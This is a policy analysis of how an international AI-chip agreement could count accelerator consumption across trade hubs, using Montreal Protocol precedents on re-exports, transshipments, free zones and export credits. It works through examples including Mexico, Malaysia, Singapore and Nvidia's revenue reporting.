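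### Counting the chips inside

An AI agreement would have to reverse the exception for products. Its definition could cover every accelerator above the minimum performance level, whether loose or inside a board, tray, server or rack, and regardless of its customs code. The customs code condition comes from Decision XIV/7. All parties would have to start applying the rule on the same date, because if only one side of a trade applied it, the chips would count twice or not at all.

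The US tariff already covers products that contain certain chips, as well as the chips themselves. *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (2026), a presidential proclamation published in the Federal Register, introduced it in January 2026. Its *Annex* applies a 25 percent duty to a "logic integrated circuit", or an article containing one, if the chip has either a TPP between 14,000 and 17,500 and bandwidth between 4,500 and 5,000 gigabytes per second, or a TPP between 20,800 and 21,100 and bandwidth between 5,800 and 6,200 gigabytes per second. According to MLex's *US imposes 25 percent tariffs on certain semiconductor chips* (2026), the duty covers chips similar to the Nvidia H200 and AMD's MI325X.

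These ranges are far too narrow for a consumption account. An H100 has too little bandwidth for the first range, and a B300 is too powerful for either. The duty applies only to goods under three computer tariff codes, so it appears not to cover an accelerator imported on its own and declared as an integrated circuit. This is almost the opposite of the ozone rule, because the tariff can apply to a chip inside a server but not to the same chip imported separately.

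### What the customs codes cover now

Most countries classify goods with the Harmonized System, in which the first six digits of a code mean the same thing everywhere and each country can add more digits. Accelerators fall under several codes as they go from packaged chips to server racks.

| Code | What it covers | AI hardware in it | Other goods in it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8542.31 | Processors and controllers | Loose accelerators | Processors for phones, cars and appliances |
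| 8473.30 | Computer parts and accessories | Accelerator boards | Ordinary computer parts |
| 8471.50 | Computer processing units | AI trays, servers and racks | Ordinary servers and some motherboards |
| 8471.80 | Other units of computers | Some add-on units with accelerators | Other add-on units |

None of the four separates AI equipment from other equipment. The GB300 rack has the American code 8471.50.0150, as does the server in U.S. Customs and Border Protection's *The tariff classification of a data processing server from Poland* (2026). In July the agency gave the same code to a motherboard for gaming, graphics and AI in *The tariff classification of a motherboard from China* (2026).

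Officials can also disagree about the code. US customs had accepted 8473.30 for the boards in *Atlas Power*, but government lawyers later argued in court that they belonged under 8543.90, which covers parts of other electrical machines. Wang ruled for 8473.30. If two countries classified the same boards differently, one could record an export of computer parts and the other an import of something else.

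Even perfect classification would not give the number of chips. In the GB300 ruling, the Taiwanese trays that enter Mexico and the finished rack that leaves both fall under 8471.50. A count of items under that code shows 18 coming in and one going out, so Mexico appears to have kept 17. But the 18 trays together contain 72 accelerators, and all 72 leave in the rack, so Mexico has kept none.

### What a declaration would have to include

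New international codes would take years. The next edition of the Harmonized System takes effect in January 2028, and the World Customs Organization's *Amendments effective from 1 January 2028* highlights new codes for vaccines, dietary supplements and plastic waste but does not mention AI hardware. If the organization returns to its usual five-year cycle, the following edition would take effect in 2033.

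Countries can add their own digits to the international codes sooner. The ozone treaty's parties did this when the international codes were too broad, and Decision XIV/7 urged governments to create national codes for the most commonly traded HCFCs. The United States regularly adds codes based on technical features. In February 2026 it created one for battery storage systems that hold at least one kilowatt-hour, according to the US International Trade Commission's *484(f) Committee Changes to the HTS and Schedule B*. The same list shows no changes to headings 8471, 8473 or 8542.

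A code for "machines containing accelerators" would not show how many accelerators were inside, so each declaration would need a second quantity. Customs forms can already record one. The February changes added weight in kilograms as a second quantity for transformers, with a note explaining which parts to weigh. Under a later USITC list, importers of silicomanganese, an alloy used in steelmaking, report both the weight of the alloy and the weight of the manganese in it, which is closer to what chips would require. An importer of servers could similarly report the number of machines and the number of accelerators in them.

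For the GB300 rack, the declaration would list one rack, 72 accelerators and the model, B300. The customs office would multiply 72 by the B300's weight of 3.79 and record about 273 H100 equivalents. Mexico would record the same amount when the trays arrived and again when the rack left, so its consumption from the trade would be zero.

Alongside the ordinary code, the tariff annex provides a second set of codes for goods that owe the duty, goods without a listed chip and goods exempt because of their use, such as those for large US data centres or for research. An AI agreement could also collect the information this way, by adding a similar code to every shipment containing accelerators, without waiting for the ordinary codes to change. The extra code would need to cover exempt goods too, because a chip adds to a country's computing power whether or not its owner pays duty.

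Exporters would have to give the same details as importers. A customs officer can't count the accelerators in a sealed rack, so the manufacturer would have to supply a parts list with serial numbers, which inspectors would check on a sample of machines. Otherwise an exporter could claim a deduction for chips that were never in the rack.

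## Recording shipments that pass through third countries

Accelerators often stop in a third country on their way from the packaging plant to the data centre. Some are only transferred between planes. Others clear customs and are stored in a warehouse or installed in servers before they leave again. If every country keeps good records, the consumption formula gives the same result in each case. The Montreal Protocol's parties did not always keep good records, and a trading hub's consumption figure could be close to zero while thousands of tonnes of chemicals moved through it.

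### Re-exports and transshipments

In 1992 the parties clarified how Article 7, the treaty's reporting rule, applies to goods that pass through a third country. UNEP's *Decision IV/14* treats a transshipment as one trade, in which the country of origin reports an export, the country of final destination reports an import, and the third country reports nothing. It treats a re-export as two trades. The country of origin reports an export to the third country, which reports the import and its own later export, and the country of final destination reports an import.

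The decision does not say how to tell transshipment from re-export. *ODS Tracking* (Brack, Saunders and colleagues, 2006) gives working definitions. It is a study for the treaty's parties by the think tank Chatham House and the campaign group Environmental Investigation Agency. Transshipped goods never leave the port, the railway wagon or a bonded warehouse, where goods can wait without being imported. Re-exported goods arrive with papers that name the middle country as their final destination, and then go somewhere else, perhaps after storage or repackaging.

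Transshipments and re-exports differ in customs status, not in how long the goods stay. A crate of accelerators could spend six months in a bonded warehouse and still be a transshipment, while another could clear customs in the morning and leave that afternoon as a re-export. For chips, assembly would usually determine which category applies. A factory that builds accelerators into servers has processed them, so they count as an import when they arrive and an export when they leave. A finished server that is only moved from one plane to another in Singapore is a transshipment.

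In 1997 the parties repeated the rule in UNEP's *Decision IX/34* as a reminder. The decision appears under the heading of compliance, which suggests that some countries were still getting the rule wrong.

### Two routes for 1,000 accelerators

Suppose country A makes 1,000 accelerators, each with a weight of 1, and they travel through country B to a data centre in country C. All three countries belong to the agreement, which counts chips whether they are loose or inside servers.

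| | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Re-export** | | | | |
| Production | 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Imports | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Exports | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 | 2,000 |
| Consumption | 0 | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| **Transshipment** | | | | |
| Production | 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Imports | 0 | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Exports | 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Consumption | 0 | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

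Consumption is the same on both routes, and the chips count toward the total for C, which uses them. But a re-export doubles the recorded trade, so an estimate of how many accelerators the world bought that adds up gross imports will count these chips twice. With a second hub on the route, it would count them three times.

The two routes also leave different records. In a transshipment, A records an export to C and C records an import from A, so an inspector can compare the two entries directly. B has no entry. In a re-export, A records an export to B, and only B's records link the chips that arrived from A to those that left for C. If B's warehouse also holds chips from other suppliers, those records may show how many chips went to C but not which supplier they came from.

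### Three faults in the records

The first fault occurs when countries classify the same shipment differently. Suppose A treats the shipment as a re-export and records 1,000 chips sent to B, but B's customs service treats it as a transshipment and records nothing. Consumption is still zero in A, zero in B and 1,000 in C. The net figures are still correct, although it looks as if 1,000 chips vanished between A and B. The net figures are also correct if A records an export to C while B records an import and an export, as long as C counts the chips only once.

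The net figures go wrong when B is inconsistent with itself.

| B records the arrival | B records the departure | B's consumption | C's consumption | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| No | No | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Yes | No | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| No | Yes | −1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |

Either mistake could happen without dishonesty. One office may handle arrivals and another departures, or a trader may bring chips in under a transit declaration and then find that the buyer wants export papers. The mistake in the bottom row is more dangerous because B's figure of −1,000 would let it import another 1,000 accelerators and still report zero consumption.

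The second fault involves timing. If B imports the chips in December and exports them in January, its consumption is +1,000 in the first year and −1,000 in the second, so B could exceed its first-year limit, just as a trader in chemicals could. The world total is still right in both years because B counts the chips over New Year. If they were in transshipment over New Year instead, no country would count them, and the world total would be 1,000 too low in the first year and 1,000 too high in the second.

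An AI agreement could help B by letting it count a re-export in the year of the import, if the chips leave within, say, 60 days and C confirms that they arrived. C would then have to count them in that earlier year as well, or the total would again be too low. A simpler fix is to judge hubs on a two-year average, though this would also let a hub exceed its limit for a year and make up for it later.

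In the third fault, C never records the arrival. Every country's consumption is then zero, and 1,000 chips are missing from the world total whichever route they took. Inspectors can trace the chips further if they were re-exported, because B's records show that they arrived there and left for C. If the chips were transshipped, inspectors have only A's statement that they were going to C. The chips could be in C, B or a fourth country, and B has no records that would rule any of these out.

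### Singapore's CFCs

Singapore reported CFC consumption of 6.6 ODP-tonnes for 2004. Brack and colleagues found in that year's customs data that the country had imported 2,008 tonnes of CFC-12 and exported 2,043 tonnes. Since Singapore did not record transshipments, they concluded that these were separate imports and exports that nearly cancelled out.

CFC-12 has an ODP of 1.0, so the tonnages can be compared directly. Imports minus exports come to −35 tonnes, while the declared consumption was 6.6 tonnes. This doesn't prove that the declaration was wrong, because the customs data left out trade with Indonesia and the declared figure covered all CFCs. The gap of about 42 tonnes is only 2 percent of either imports or exports, but it is six times the declared consumption.

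Singapore presumably did use very little of the gas, so the formula worked as intended. But nobody could have told from the consumption tables that Singapore was a country to ask about a missing shipment.

In 2005, Mauritius imported around 50 tonnes of the refrigerant R-22 that later left the country, and its authorities could not find out which port it went to. Officials in Mauritius and South Africa told the researchers that transit trade was probably the biggest single cause of illegal trade in CFCs. This was their opinion, and it was hard to test because most countries did not collect data on transit.

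Brack and colleagues thought it likely that many countries ignored the distinction between re-export and transshipment in practice, and that some treated re-exports as transshipments and so reported neither the import nor the re-export. Leaving out both would have kept their consumption figures correct but removed the evidence of where the chemicals had been.

### Free trade zones and goods in transit

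A free trade zone is an area where a government suspends some tariffs and paperwork to attract business. The Montreal Protocol has no exception for these zones, but some governments behaved as if it did. Malaysia told the researchers that its zone counted as outside the country and that its prohibition order did not apply there, although enforcement officers could act on a tip. Mauritius had no control over trade in its zones, and Indonesia had no specific rules for ozone-depleting chemicals moving in and out of them.

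A company can build a data centre in a free zone and run accelerators there for years, whereas CFCs in a free zone are usually awaiting shipment elsewhere. If the host country doesn't count deliveries to the zone as imports, those chips never enter any country's consumption figure. An AI agreement would have to state that a country's account covers all of its territory, including free zones.

Goods in transit are harder to police because officials may have no right to open the container. Singapore's authorities did not monitor ozone-depleting chemicals in transit, and they had no legal power to inspect them because the Montreal Protocol did not require it. They did act on tips about hazardous waste, which the Basel Convention controls even in transit. In the Netherlands, traders could move goods between containers, and containers between ports such as Rotterdam and Ostend, while the goods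 were still officially in transit. Dutch customs officers did not routinely inspect these goods, though they could act on a definite suspicion. Environment ministry inspectors could check them routinely.

A few countries went further than the treaty required. Argentina required a licence for everything entering or leaving a free zone. Belize is a transit point between Mexico, Guatemala and other parts of Latin America. It required traders in its zones to get a permit for each transit shipment and to report their data regularly, and it let customs officers inspect the cargo. Brack and colleagues called this "extremely valuable", but they gave no figures for what it caught.

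### The places chips pass through

Accelerators pass through several kinds of hub, and each would strain the account in a different way.

Mexico assembles computer servers. It exported $82.9 billion of them in the first half of 2026, according to S&P Global Market Intelligence's *Picture This* (2026), and 93.9 percent of its server exports in the twelve months to June went to the United States. The bank Banamex estimates that Mexico supplied 34.5 percent of US server imports in the first half of 2026 and Taiwan supplied 36 percent, according to Mexico News Daily's *Mexico moves past Taiwan as the top AI server exporter*.

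In the same six months, Mexico imported $28.4 billion of servers from Taiwan. If the formula used dollars instead of chip counts, those two flows would give Mexico a consumption of about −$54 billion, which makes no sense for a country that doesn't make accelerators. *Implications of Increasing Mexican Exports of AI Data Servers* (2026), an article on a trade law blog, puts the Mexican share of a server's value at 3 to 7 percent. Mexico therefore added at most about $6 billion of the exports' value, and parts worth some $77 billion must have come from abroad, many of them from countries other than Taiwan or under other customs codes. Counting the accelerators in each shipment would bring Mexico's figure to roughly zero.

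Some of those parts cross the United States first. According to the same article, parts landed at the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach can reach Mexico in under two days. An accelerator that took this route to a factory in Ciudad Juárez, on the Texas border, and then went by truck to a data centre in Texas would enter the United States twice. The first crossing is a transshipment and should not be counted in the US account. If American customs recorded it as an import but missed the exit to Mexico, the US account would show two chips for every one installed.

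Malaysia is a transit route for AI chips and also a destination, since it has a large data centre industry. Taiwanese government data showed $6.45 billion of graphics processors going to Malaysia in the first four months of 2025, compared with $4.88 billion in all of 2024, according to TrendForce's *Malaysia’s April NVIDIA GPU Imports Hit Record USD 2.74B* (2025). TrendForce took the figures from a news site and a post on X. Observers asked at the time whether the chips were going on to China. Answering that requires export figures too, because import figures don't show whether chips stay in a country's data centres or are forwarded to a neighbour.

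Current export figures are little help in tracking AI chips through third countries. Malaysia's exports of electrical and electronic goods reached a record $22.2 billion in April 2026, according to KrASIA's *Malaysia, Singapore exports surge on AI boom, defying Middle East shock*, but that category includes everything from household appliances to servers. Even narrower codes cannot by themselves separate AI servers from cheap laptops, according to Tom's Hardware's *Massive 366 percent chip shipment surge to Malaysia*.

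Hong Kong exported $36.5 billion of data-processing machines in 2024, slightly more than Mexico, according to World Trade Organization (WTO) figures in Opportimes (2025). Hong Kong manufactures very little, so most of these must have been re-exports. It also has its own customs service, so negotiators would have to decide whether it shares an account with mainland China. If it did, a server sent from Hong Kong to Shenzhen wouldn't be counted as trade, just as shipments within the European Union aren't under the ozone treaty. If it didn't, Hong Kong would be a hub like Singapore, with large imports and exports but a small net figure.

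The Gulf states have all these problems. Dubai is a trading hub that does much of its business through free zones such as Jebel Ali, while the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia are also building data centres to keep the chips they buy. The Montreal Protocol's tables for 2023 have no HFC figures for either country. If a chip account had a similar gap, it would omit both a trading hub and a large final buyer, and nobody could tell how many of the missing chips had been re-exported and how many had stayed.

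Singapore would probably be the easiest hub to misjudge, because the best-known figure for its chip trade is not a trade figure at all.

### Three maps of the same sales

For the quarter ending 27 April 2025, Nvidia reported its sales by customers' billing address. Singapore came second, with $9.0 billion, a fifth of the total. Nvidia explained in a footnote that customers used Singapore to centralise their invoices and that the products were "almost always shipped elsewhere". For the data centre chips subject to US export controls, more than 99 percent of the sales billed to Singapore were orders from customers based in the United States.

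In the third quarter of its fiscal 2026, which ended in October 2025, Nvidia switched to reporting revenue by the location of customers' headquarters. Nvidia's *Segment Information*, from its annual report, states that this better represents the geography of its revenue. In May 2026, Nvidia's *Form 10-Q* (2026) restated the April 2025 quarter on the new basis, so there are now two geographic breakdowns of the same sales.

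| Quarter to 27 April 2025, $ million | By billing address | By headquarters |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 20,739 | 25,685 |
| Singapore | 9,017 | Included in "Other" |
| Taiwan | 7,158 | 7,648 |
| China, including Hong Kong | 5,522 | 9,659 |
| Other | 1,626 | 1,070 |
| **Total** | **44,062** | **44,062** |

Both versions cover the same chips, but in the second, Singapore disappears from the list and China's share rises by three-quarters. Customers headquartered in China evidently placed more than $4 billion of orders through addresses outside the country, though neither table shows where those addresses were.

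A consumption account needs to record where the chips physically went. Nvidia warns that neither of its methods, which sort sales by billing address and by customer headquarters, shows this. Suppose an American cloud company buys servers for a data centre in Malaysia, has the invoice sent to its office in Singapore, and has the servers shipped directly from a factory in Taiwan to the data centre. The sale is counted under Singapore by billing address and under the United States by headquarters, but the consumption account should charge the servers to Malaysia, which imports them.

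The customer may not be the company that will use the chips. Taiwanese manufacturers buy accelerators from Nvidia and sell finished servers to others, so in fiscal 2026 Nvidia recorded $42.3 billion in sales to customers headquartered in Taiwan. Nvidia estimated that 76 percent of its data centre revenue from those customers was for end customers based in the United States and Europe. But this too is an estimate of where companies are based, and an American company's servers may be in Finland or Johor.

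In the quarter to 26 April 2026, the United States, Taiwan and China accounted for all but $1.3 billion of Nvidia's $81.6 billion in sales. Singapore, Malaysia, Mexico and the Gulf were all included in the remaining 1.6 percent. Breaking down sales by headquarters helps show who controls the chips, which may matter more than location for some purposes, but it would be almost useless for checking a hub's imports.

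### Malaysia's permit rule

Malaysia has gone further than the ozone treaty by controlling chips that only pass through its territory. On 14 July 2025, its Ministry of Investment, Trade and Industry announced in *Export, Transshipment and Transit of High-Performance AI Chips of US Origin* (2025) that all exports, transshipments and transits of these chips would need a permit, effective immediately. The ministry described the rule as a way to close gaps while the government considered adding the chips to its permanent list of controlled goods.

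The legal text is narrower than the announcement. MITI's *Directive of the Strategic Trade Controller No. 1/2025* (2025) requires 30 days' notice from anyone who knows, or has reasonable grounds to suspect, that the chips are for a "restricted activity", which the law defines as one connected with weapons of mass destruction. The authorities then decide whether the shipment may go ahead, and the trader applies for a permit. According to the law firm Rahmat Lim's *Malaysia implements export control measures on advanced AI chips* (2025), a plain reading of the directive means that a trader with no such knowledge or suspicion has no duty to give notice. The firm added that it was unclear whether the ministry would demand notice in every case. It also noted that the directive is broader than the announcement in one respect, since it applies to chips from any country.

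A consumption account could copy two features of the rule. The rule covers computers and electronic assemblies that contain the chips, so a trader can't avoid it by shipping servers. It also requires an application to include the re-export licence from the country the chips came from, which links their departure from Malaysia to an earlier record in another country.

Malaysia's directive would leave out some chips. It covers any chip with a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800 or more, and less powerful data centre chips with a high enough performance density, meaning performance per square millimetre of silicon. Nvidia's H20 has a TPP of 2,368 and a performance density of about 2.9. It would need a TPP of at least 2,400 or a density of at least 3.2 to be covered, so it can cross Malaysia without notice under this rule. An account might still include the H20, which has more memory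 bandwidth than an H100, but it could not rely on the permits for its H20 figures.

Malaysia notified the measure to the WTO in July 2026 as an export licensing requirement, and the WTO's *Malaysia #11044 (v.1)* (2026) lists it as in force. Teoh (2026), in *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling*, reported that the country requires a permit to export AI chips but no licence to import them. In November 2026, after allegations that the Singapore company Megaspeed had diverted Nvidia chips to China, the ministry was still checking with customs whether any of the chips brought into Malaysia had left again.

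On 1 December Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, asked parliament how the country could enforce American rules "if we don't even know who are importing these chips". His government had asked the United States for a list of importers, according to The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026). With that list, Malaysia could track shipments in a registry and check that companies had not secretly sent the chips on.

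Malaysia could not currently calculate its consumption of accelerators. Customs records the imports under codes that mix them with other goods, and the permits cover only some of the exports. If Malaysia subtracted the permitted exports from an incomplete count of imports, it would deduct chips it had never added, like country B in the bottom row of the table of faults.

### Which repairs would help

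Publishing gross imports and exports beside each country's consumption would be the least expensive option. Brack and colleagues recommended this for ozone-depleting chemicals, to show which countries were major transit points. Governments would need the gross figures anyway to calculate the net figure, so this would require no new inspections.

Companies may object that the figures expose their business, especially in a country with only one or two buyers. The same concern made some customs services reluctant to give import data even to their own environment ministries. Publishing annual totals in H100 equivalents, without the chip models or buyers' names, would address most of this concern. The larger limitation is that gross figures leave out transshipments, so a trader could avoid attention by keeping chips in transit.

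Transit permits would cover that gap, and they are more practical for accelerators than they were for refrigerants. Singapore's 2,008 tonnes of CFC-12 would fill nearly 150,000 of the 13.6-kilogram cylinders that smugglers preferred. By comparison, a thousand B300s fit in 14 racks, each with a known maker and serial numbers. An official could check one rack in a shipment against its papers without delaying traffic through the port.

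The permits can't be used to count shipments if traders need one only when they suspect a forbidden use, as the text of Malaysia's directive implies. The agreement would have to require a permit for every consignment above the minimum performance level and give customs officers the power to open those consignments. All the hubs would also have to start together, because a 30-day wait in Malaysia gives traders a good reason to route chips through a hub without one. If two hubs on the same route each imposed the wait in turn, the delay would be a heavy burden on honest trade. A single permit, issued at the start of the journey and valid in every country along the way, would avoid the second wait.

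The exporter could also name the country of final destination on every shipment. For transshipments, Decision IV/14 already requires the country of origin to report an export to the final destination. For re-exports, it requires only the next stop. If the final destination were also named, C would know that 1,000 chips were on their way even before B sent them.

The final destination is probably the most useful of the three for tracing chips but the weakest as evidence, because at first it is only the seller's word. A distributor may import stock before it has a buyer, a buyer may resell on the way, and a smuggler will name whichever country attracts the least attention. So for the consumption figure, B should still record an import and an export if the chips clear its customs, whatever final destination A has written down.

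The named destination becomes evidence only when C confirms the arrival, and the countries' records must refer to the same chips. A consignment number would link the records if it were assigned at export from A and stayed with the shipment. B would record the number when the chips entered and again when they left, even if they had been built into servers in between, and C would record it on arrival. If B split the 1,000 accelerators between two buyers, it would issue two new numbers that both referred to the original. An inspector who found 600 chips in C could then ask B to account for the other 400, and B would have to show that it still had them or say where they had gone.

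## Crediting exports, and refusing credit for sales outside the agreement

Exporting an accelerator lowers a country's consumption by one, so the country can produce or import another without exceeding its limit. A government that has divided its limit among companies must decide which company may use that extra allowance and what documents the company must show. The Montreal Protocol leaves those decisions to each government, but since 1993 it has not let countries subtract exports to non-parties from their consumption.

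### How the United States divided its limit among companies

According to *Stratospheric Ozone* (Nangle 1989), the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) considered auctioning permits, charging fees, banning particular uses and giving companies quotas. It chose quotas, which it called allowances. Companies might have paid the fees and kept using as much as before, and EPA doubted it had the legal power to collect revenue from fees or auctions. The drawback of quotas was that the profits from scarcity would go to the five producers and about ten importers already in the business.

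EPA issued separate allowances for production and consumption. Companies that made the chemicals in 1986 got production allowances equal to their output that year. Companies that made or imported them got consumption allowances equal to their 1986 production plus imports minus exports. A producer had to use one allowance of each type for every weighted kilogram it made, while an importer needed only consumption allowances.

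Suppose a company made 100 tonnes in 1986 and exported 20, so it has allowances to produce 100 and consume 80. After making 80 tonnes, it has no consumption allowances left and has to stop. If it exports 20 of those tonnes, EPA gives it 20 more consumption allowances and it can make another 20. It ends the year with 100 tonnes made, 20 exported and 80 left in the country. If it exports one more tonne, it gets another consumption allowance but has no production allowances left, so it can import a tonne but not make one.

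### What counts as proof of export

EPA first proposed to return allowances only when the chemicals reached their destination. It feared that companies would otherwise export large amounts at the end of the year to stay within the limit, and that no country would count the chemicals until they arrived. The final rule treated a shipment as an export once it left the United States. Nangle notes that waiting for arrival could have left companies too little time to use the returned allowances, and that the buyer's country would have to count the chemicals in the next period anyway.

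A later rule for HCFCs, reproduced by J. J. Keller (2023), a publisher of compliance guides, lets an exporter recover allowances only if someone used consumption allowances to make or import the same goods. Without this condition, a company could gain allowances by exporting recycled gas for which no one had used any.

The United States now runs a similar system for HFCs under the American Innovation and Manufacturing (AIM) Act of 2020. One allowance covers one tonne of carbon dioxide equivalent, so a company that exports 10 tonnes of HFC-134a, which is weighted at 1,430, can request 14,300 consumption allowances. The request must name the buyer, the chemical, the quantity, the supplier, the port and date of departure, and the destination country, and include the invoice and the bill of lading, which is the carrier's receipt for the cargo. These papers are good evidence that the goods left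 but don't prove they arrived.

EPA also tried to require a QR code on HFC cylinders so it could track each one through the supply chain. A federal appeals court struck down the requirement in 2023 because the act did not authorise it. A government that wanted to track accelerators by serial number would be wise to write that power explicitly into the law.

The company that makes a chemical is not always the one that exports it. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, companies that make HCFCs with special export allowances have to list the American firms that bought the chemicals and sent them to another party to the Protocol. The paperwork has been modest so far. EPA estimated in *Recordkeeping and Reporting of the Production, Import, Export, Destruction, Transhipment* that its rules for ozone-depleting chemicals would take about 98 companies and 1,102 laboratories, pesticide users and other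 third parties a total of 2,940 hours a year. Paperwork for chips would take longer if companies had to record every serial number.

### Who would hold the allowances for chips

If chips count as produced when they are packaged, the producer is the company that runs the packaging plant. For most Nvidia accelerators, that is TSMC or one of its subcontractors, which package chips to order and do not choose the buyers. It would make sense to give production allowances to the packager and consumption allowances to the owner of the chips, which knows where they are going and can collect the papers. In Taiwan the owner would often be Nvidia, so the government would need a local subsidiary it could hold responsible.

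A server assembler would need consumption allowances for the accelerators it imports, even if it exports them all. Suppose a Mexican factory imports 1,000 accelerators every month and ships them out in racks two months later. If it gets its allowances back as soon as the racks leave, it needs 2,000 allowances. Each month of delay in returning them adds 1,000, and if they were returned only at the end of the year, it would need 12,000. A small assembler could go out of business waiting for its allowances. Mexico already lets factories import parts for export without paying duty, and it could similarly issue temporary chip allowances and cancel them when the racks leave.

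The best proof of arrival would be an import record from the buyer's customs service showing the consignment number and the number of accelerators. The exporter could get its allowances back when the shipment leaves, to avoid holding up trade, and lose them again if the buyer's country had not confirmed the arrival within, say, 60 days.

Returning allowances when goods leave a country creates a risk if the goods then go somewhere else. Suppose a company in country A packages 1,000 accelerators, sends them to country C and gets 1,000 allowances back. It uses these to package another 1,000 for buyers at home. But a broker diverts the first shipment to country D, which is outside the agreement, and C never records it. A's consumption is 2,000 − 1,000 = 1,000 and C's is zero, so the members count only 1,000 of the 2,000 accelerators packaged.

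To correct this, A would have to cancel the export credit and take 1,000 allowances back from the company. Canceling the credit would raise A's consumption to 2,000. If the company had already used the allowances, A could deduct them from the company's allocation for the next year. EPA can similarly take HFC allowances away from companies that break its rules.

If the broker diverts the chips after C has confirmed their arrival, A's credit should stand. C has already counted the chips as an import and gets no deduction for sending them to an outsider, so they still count toward its consumption. Under this rule, A's liability clearly ends when C confirms arrival, and C has a reason to stop chips from being smuggled out. However, C also has a reason not to confirm arrivals, since each one adds to its consumption.

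### Why sales to non-parties earn no credit

The 1987 treaty let developed countries export to non-parties but barred developing countries from doing so. According to the OECD, the London and Copenhagen amendments extended the ban to all parties. It covered the original CFCs and halons from January 1993, when the subtraction rule also took effect.

Refusing credit for CFC sales to non-parties therefore made little difference to countries that accepted the export ban, since they could not legally make those sales anyway. It mattered more for countries that had joined the treaty but not the London Amendment. In 1997, 163 countries had ratified the treaty, but only 116 had ratified the amendment.

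These rules belong to a wider set of trade bans in Article 4. Members also had to stop importing the chemicals from non-parties, and later many products that contained them. The bans were meant to persuade countries to join and to stop factories from moving to countries that hadn't. In a 1987 cable, *Cable State 319737 to All Diplomatic*, the U.S. Department of State said the US government hoped enough countries would join to keep the use of these restrictions to a minimum.

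By 2009 every country had joined the treaty, so the bans mattered less, according to the WTO's *Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer and Montreal Protocol*. The 2016 amendment on HFCs made the bans relevant again, because a country that hasn't accepted it counts as a non-party for those chemicals. After 1 January 2033, the AIM Act also prohibits exporting HFCs to countries that EPA finds have no similar controls.

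Article 4 lets members trade with a non-party if a meeting of the parties finds that the country complies fully and it has submitted data to show this. US regulations use the same test, as J. J. Keller shows, and the Code of Federal Regulations' *Appendix C to Subpart A of Part 82* (2012) has a list for nations that comply but are not parties. But the text of Article 3 published by the Ozone Secretariat has no matching exception. Read literally, the treaty lets a member sell to a complying non-party but not subtract the sale when calculating its consumption.

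For chips, that gap could cause double counting. Suppose country A packages 100 accelerators, each with a weight of 1, and exports them all.

| Buyer of A's 100 chips | A's consumption | Buyer's consumption | Total counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| A member | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| An outsider that keeps no account | 100 | Not counted | 100 |
| An outsider that complies, with no credit for A | 100 | 100 | 200 |
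| An outsider that complies, with credit for A | 0 | 100 | 100 |

When the outsider does not account for its imports, all 100 chips count toward A's consumption, although none of them stayed there. This rule stops members from supplying the rest of the world without limit. Once an outsider reports its imports and accepts a limit, there is no reason to keep counting those exports against A, so a chip agreement should extend the exception to the consumption calculation.

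The cost to A depends on how tight its limit is. If A may consume 500 units, selling 100 to an outsider leaves 400 for its own buyers. If those buyers would pay $5,000 for an allowance, the outsider has to pay at least $5,000 extra per chip to make the sale worthwhile. If A has allowances to spare, the sale costs it almost nothing.

For Taiwan, the rule would come close to banning sales to non-members. Suppose Taiwan packages 5 million chips a year, keeps 100,000 and has a consumption limit of 100,000. It can sell the other 4.9 million to members, but every chip it sells to a non-member has to come out of the 100,000 meant for its own use. The United States, with a much higher limit, could sell the same number to non-members and use up only a small share of its limit.

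### When the outsider is China

The ozone rules put the most pressure on countries that needed to sell to members. South Korea's production of ozone-depleting chemicals grew from 36 percent of its consumption in 1989 to 52 percent in 1990, and the OECD thought the country could probably have become self-sufficient. But South Korea had exported $13.5 billion of electronics in 1989, and the treaty threatened its access to American and European buyers. It joined in 1992. The OECD gives several other reasons why countries joined, including financial help, and does not claim to separate their effects.

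China was harder to persuade. China and India made clear that they would join only if they got enough money to pay for the change. Richer countries created a fund that set aside an extra $80 million for them in its first three years. China's consumption of CFCs and halons still almost doubled between 1986 and 1994, as the treaty allowed.

The trade bans would probably put less pressure on China over chips than they put on Korea over CFCs. China's accelerators mostly go to its own data centres, so it would lose little if members stopped importing them. Members could also threaten to ban goods and services made with uncounted chips, but this would be hard to enforce because an AI model carries no trace of the chips that trained it. The ozone parties gave up a similar idea in 1993, when their experts advised that detecting tiny traces of CFCs in finished goods would cost too much.

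China can also replace some of what it can't buy. Suppose members make 1,000 units a year and sell 300 to China, which makes another 100 itself. World supply is 1,100 and China gets 400. If members stop selling to China and China raises its own output to 300, it gets 100 fewer units than before, but world supply rises to 1,300 because members keep the 300 they used to sell. The members' recorded consumption is 1,000 in both cases.

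That result may suit a government that mainly wants to limit China's computing power, but it wouldn't suit an agreement to limit computing power worldwide, which would need China as a member with its own limit.

The United States currently relies on licences. The January 2026 export rule limits sales of each product to China and Macau to half the amount shipped to American customers. If American customers receive 100,000 H200s, China and Macau can receive up to 50,000, and that limit rises as American customers receive more.

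The licensing rule allows more exports as the American market grows. A consumption limit without export credit would have the opposite effect, because chips sold at home and abroad would count against the same limit. If the United States could consume 150,000 units and used its whole limit on 100,000 H200s for American customers and 50,000 for China, another 10,000 at home would mean 10,000 fewer for China.

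Licensing can also block sales of particular chips or to particular buyers. A B300 is too powerful for case-by-case review under the January rule, but in a consumption account it counts only as 3.79 H100 equivalents. A government worried about who gets the most powerful chips would need licences alongside the account.

The January rule could also change which country's consumption includes a sale to China. An accelerator shipped straight from Taiwan to China would count towards Taiwan's consumption, because Taiwan would get no credit for the export. But the rule requires an American laboratory to test a sample from every shipment. If the whole shipment clears customs in the United States for this test, Taiwan gets credit for an export to a member. The United States then records an import and gets no credit for sending the chips on to China, so the sale counts towards American consumption.

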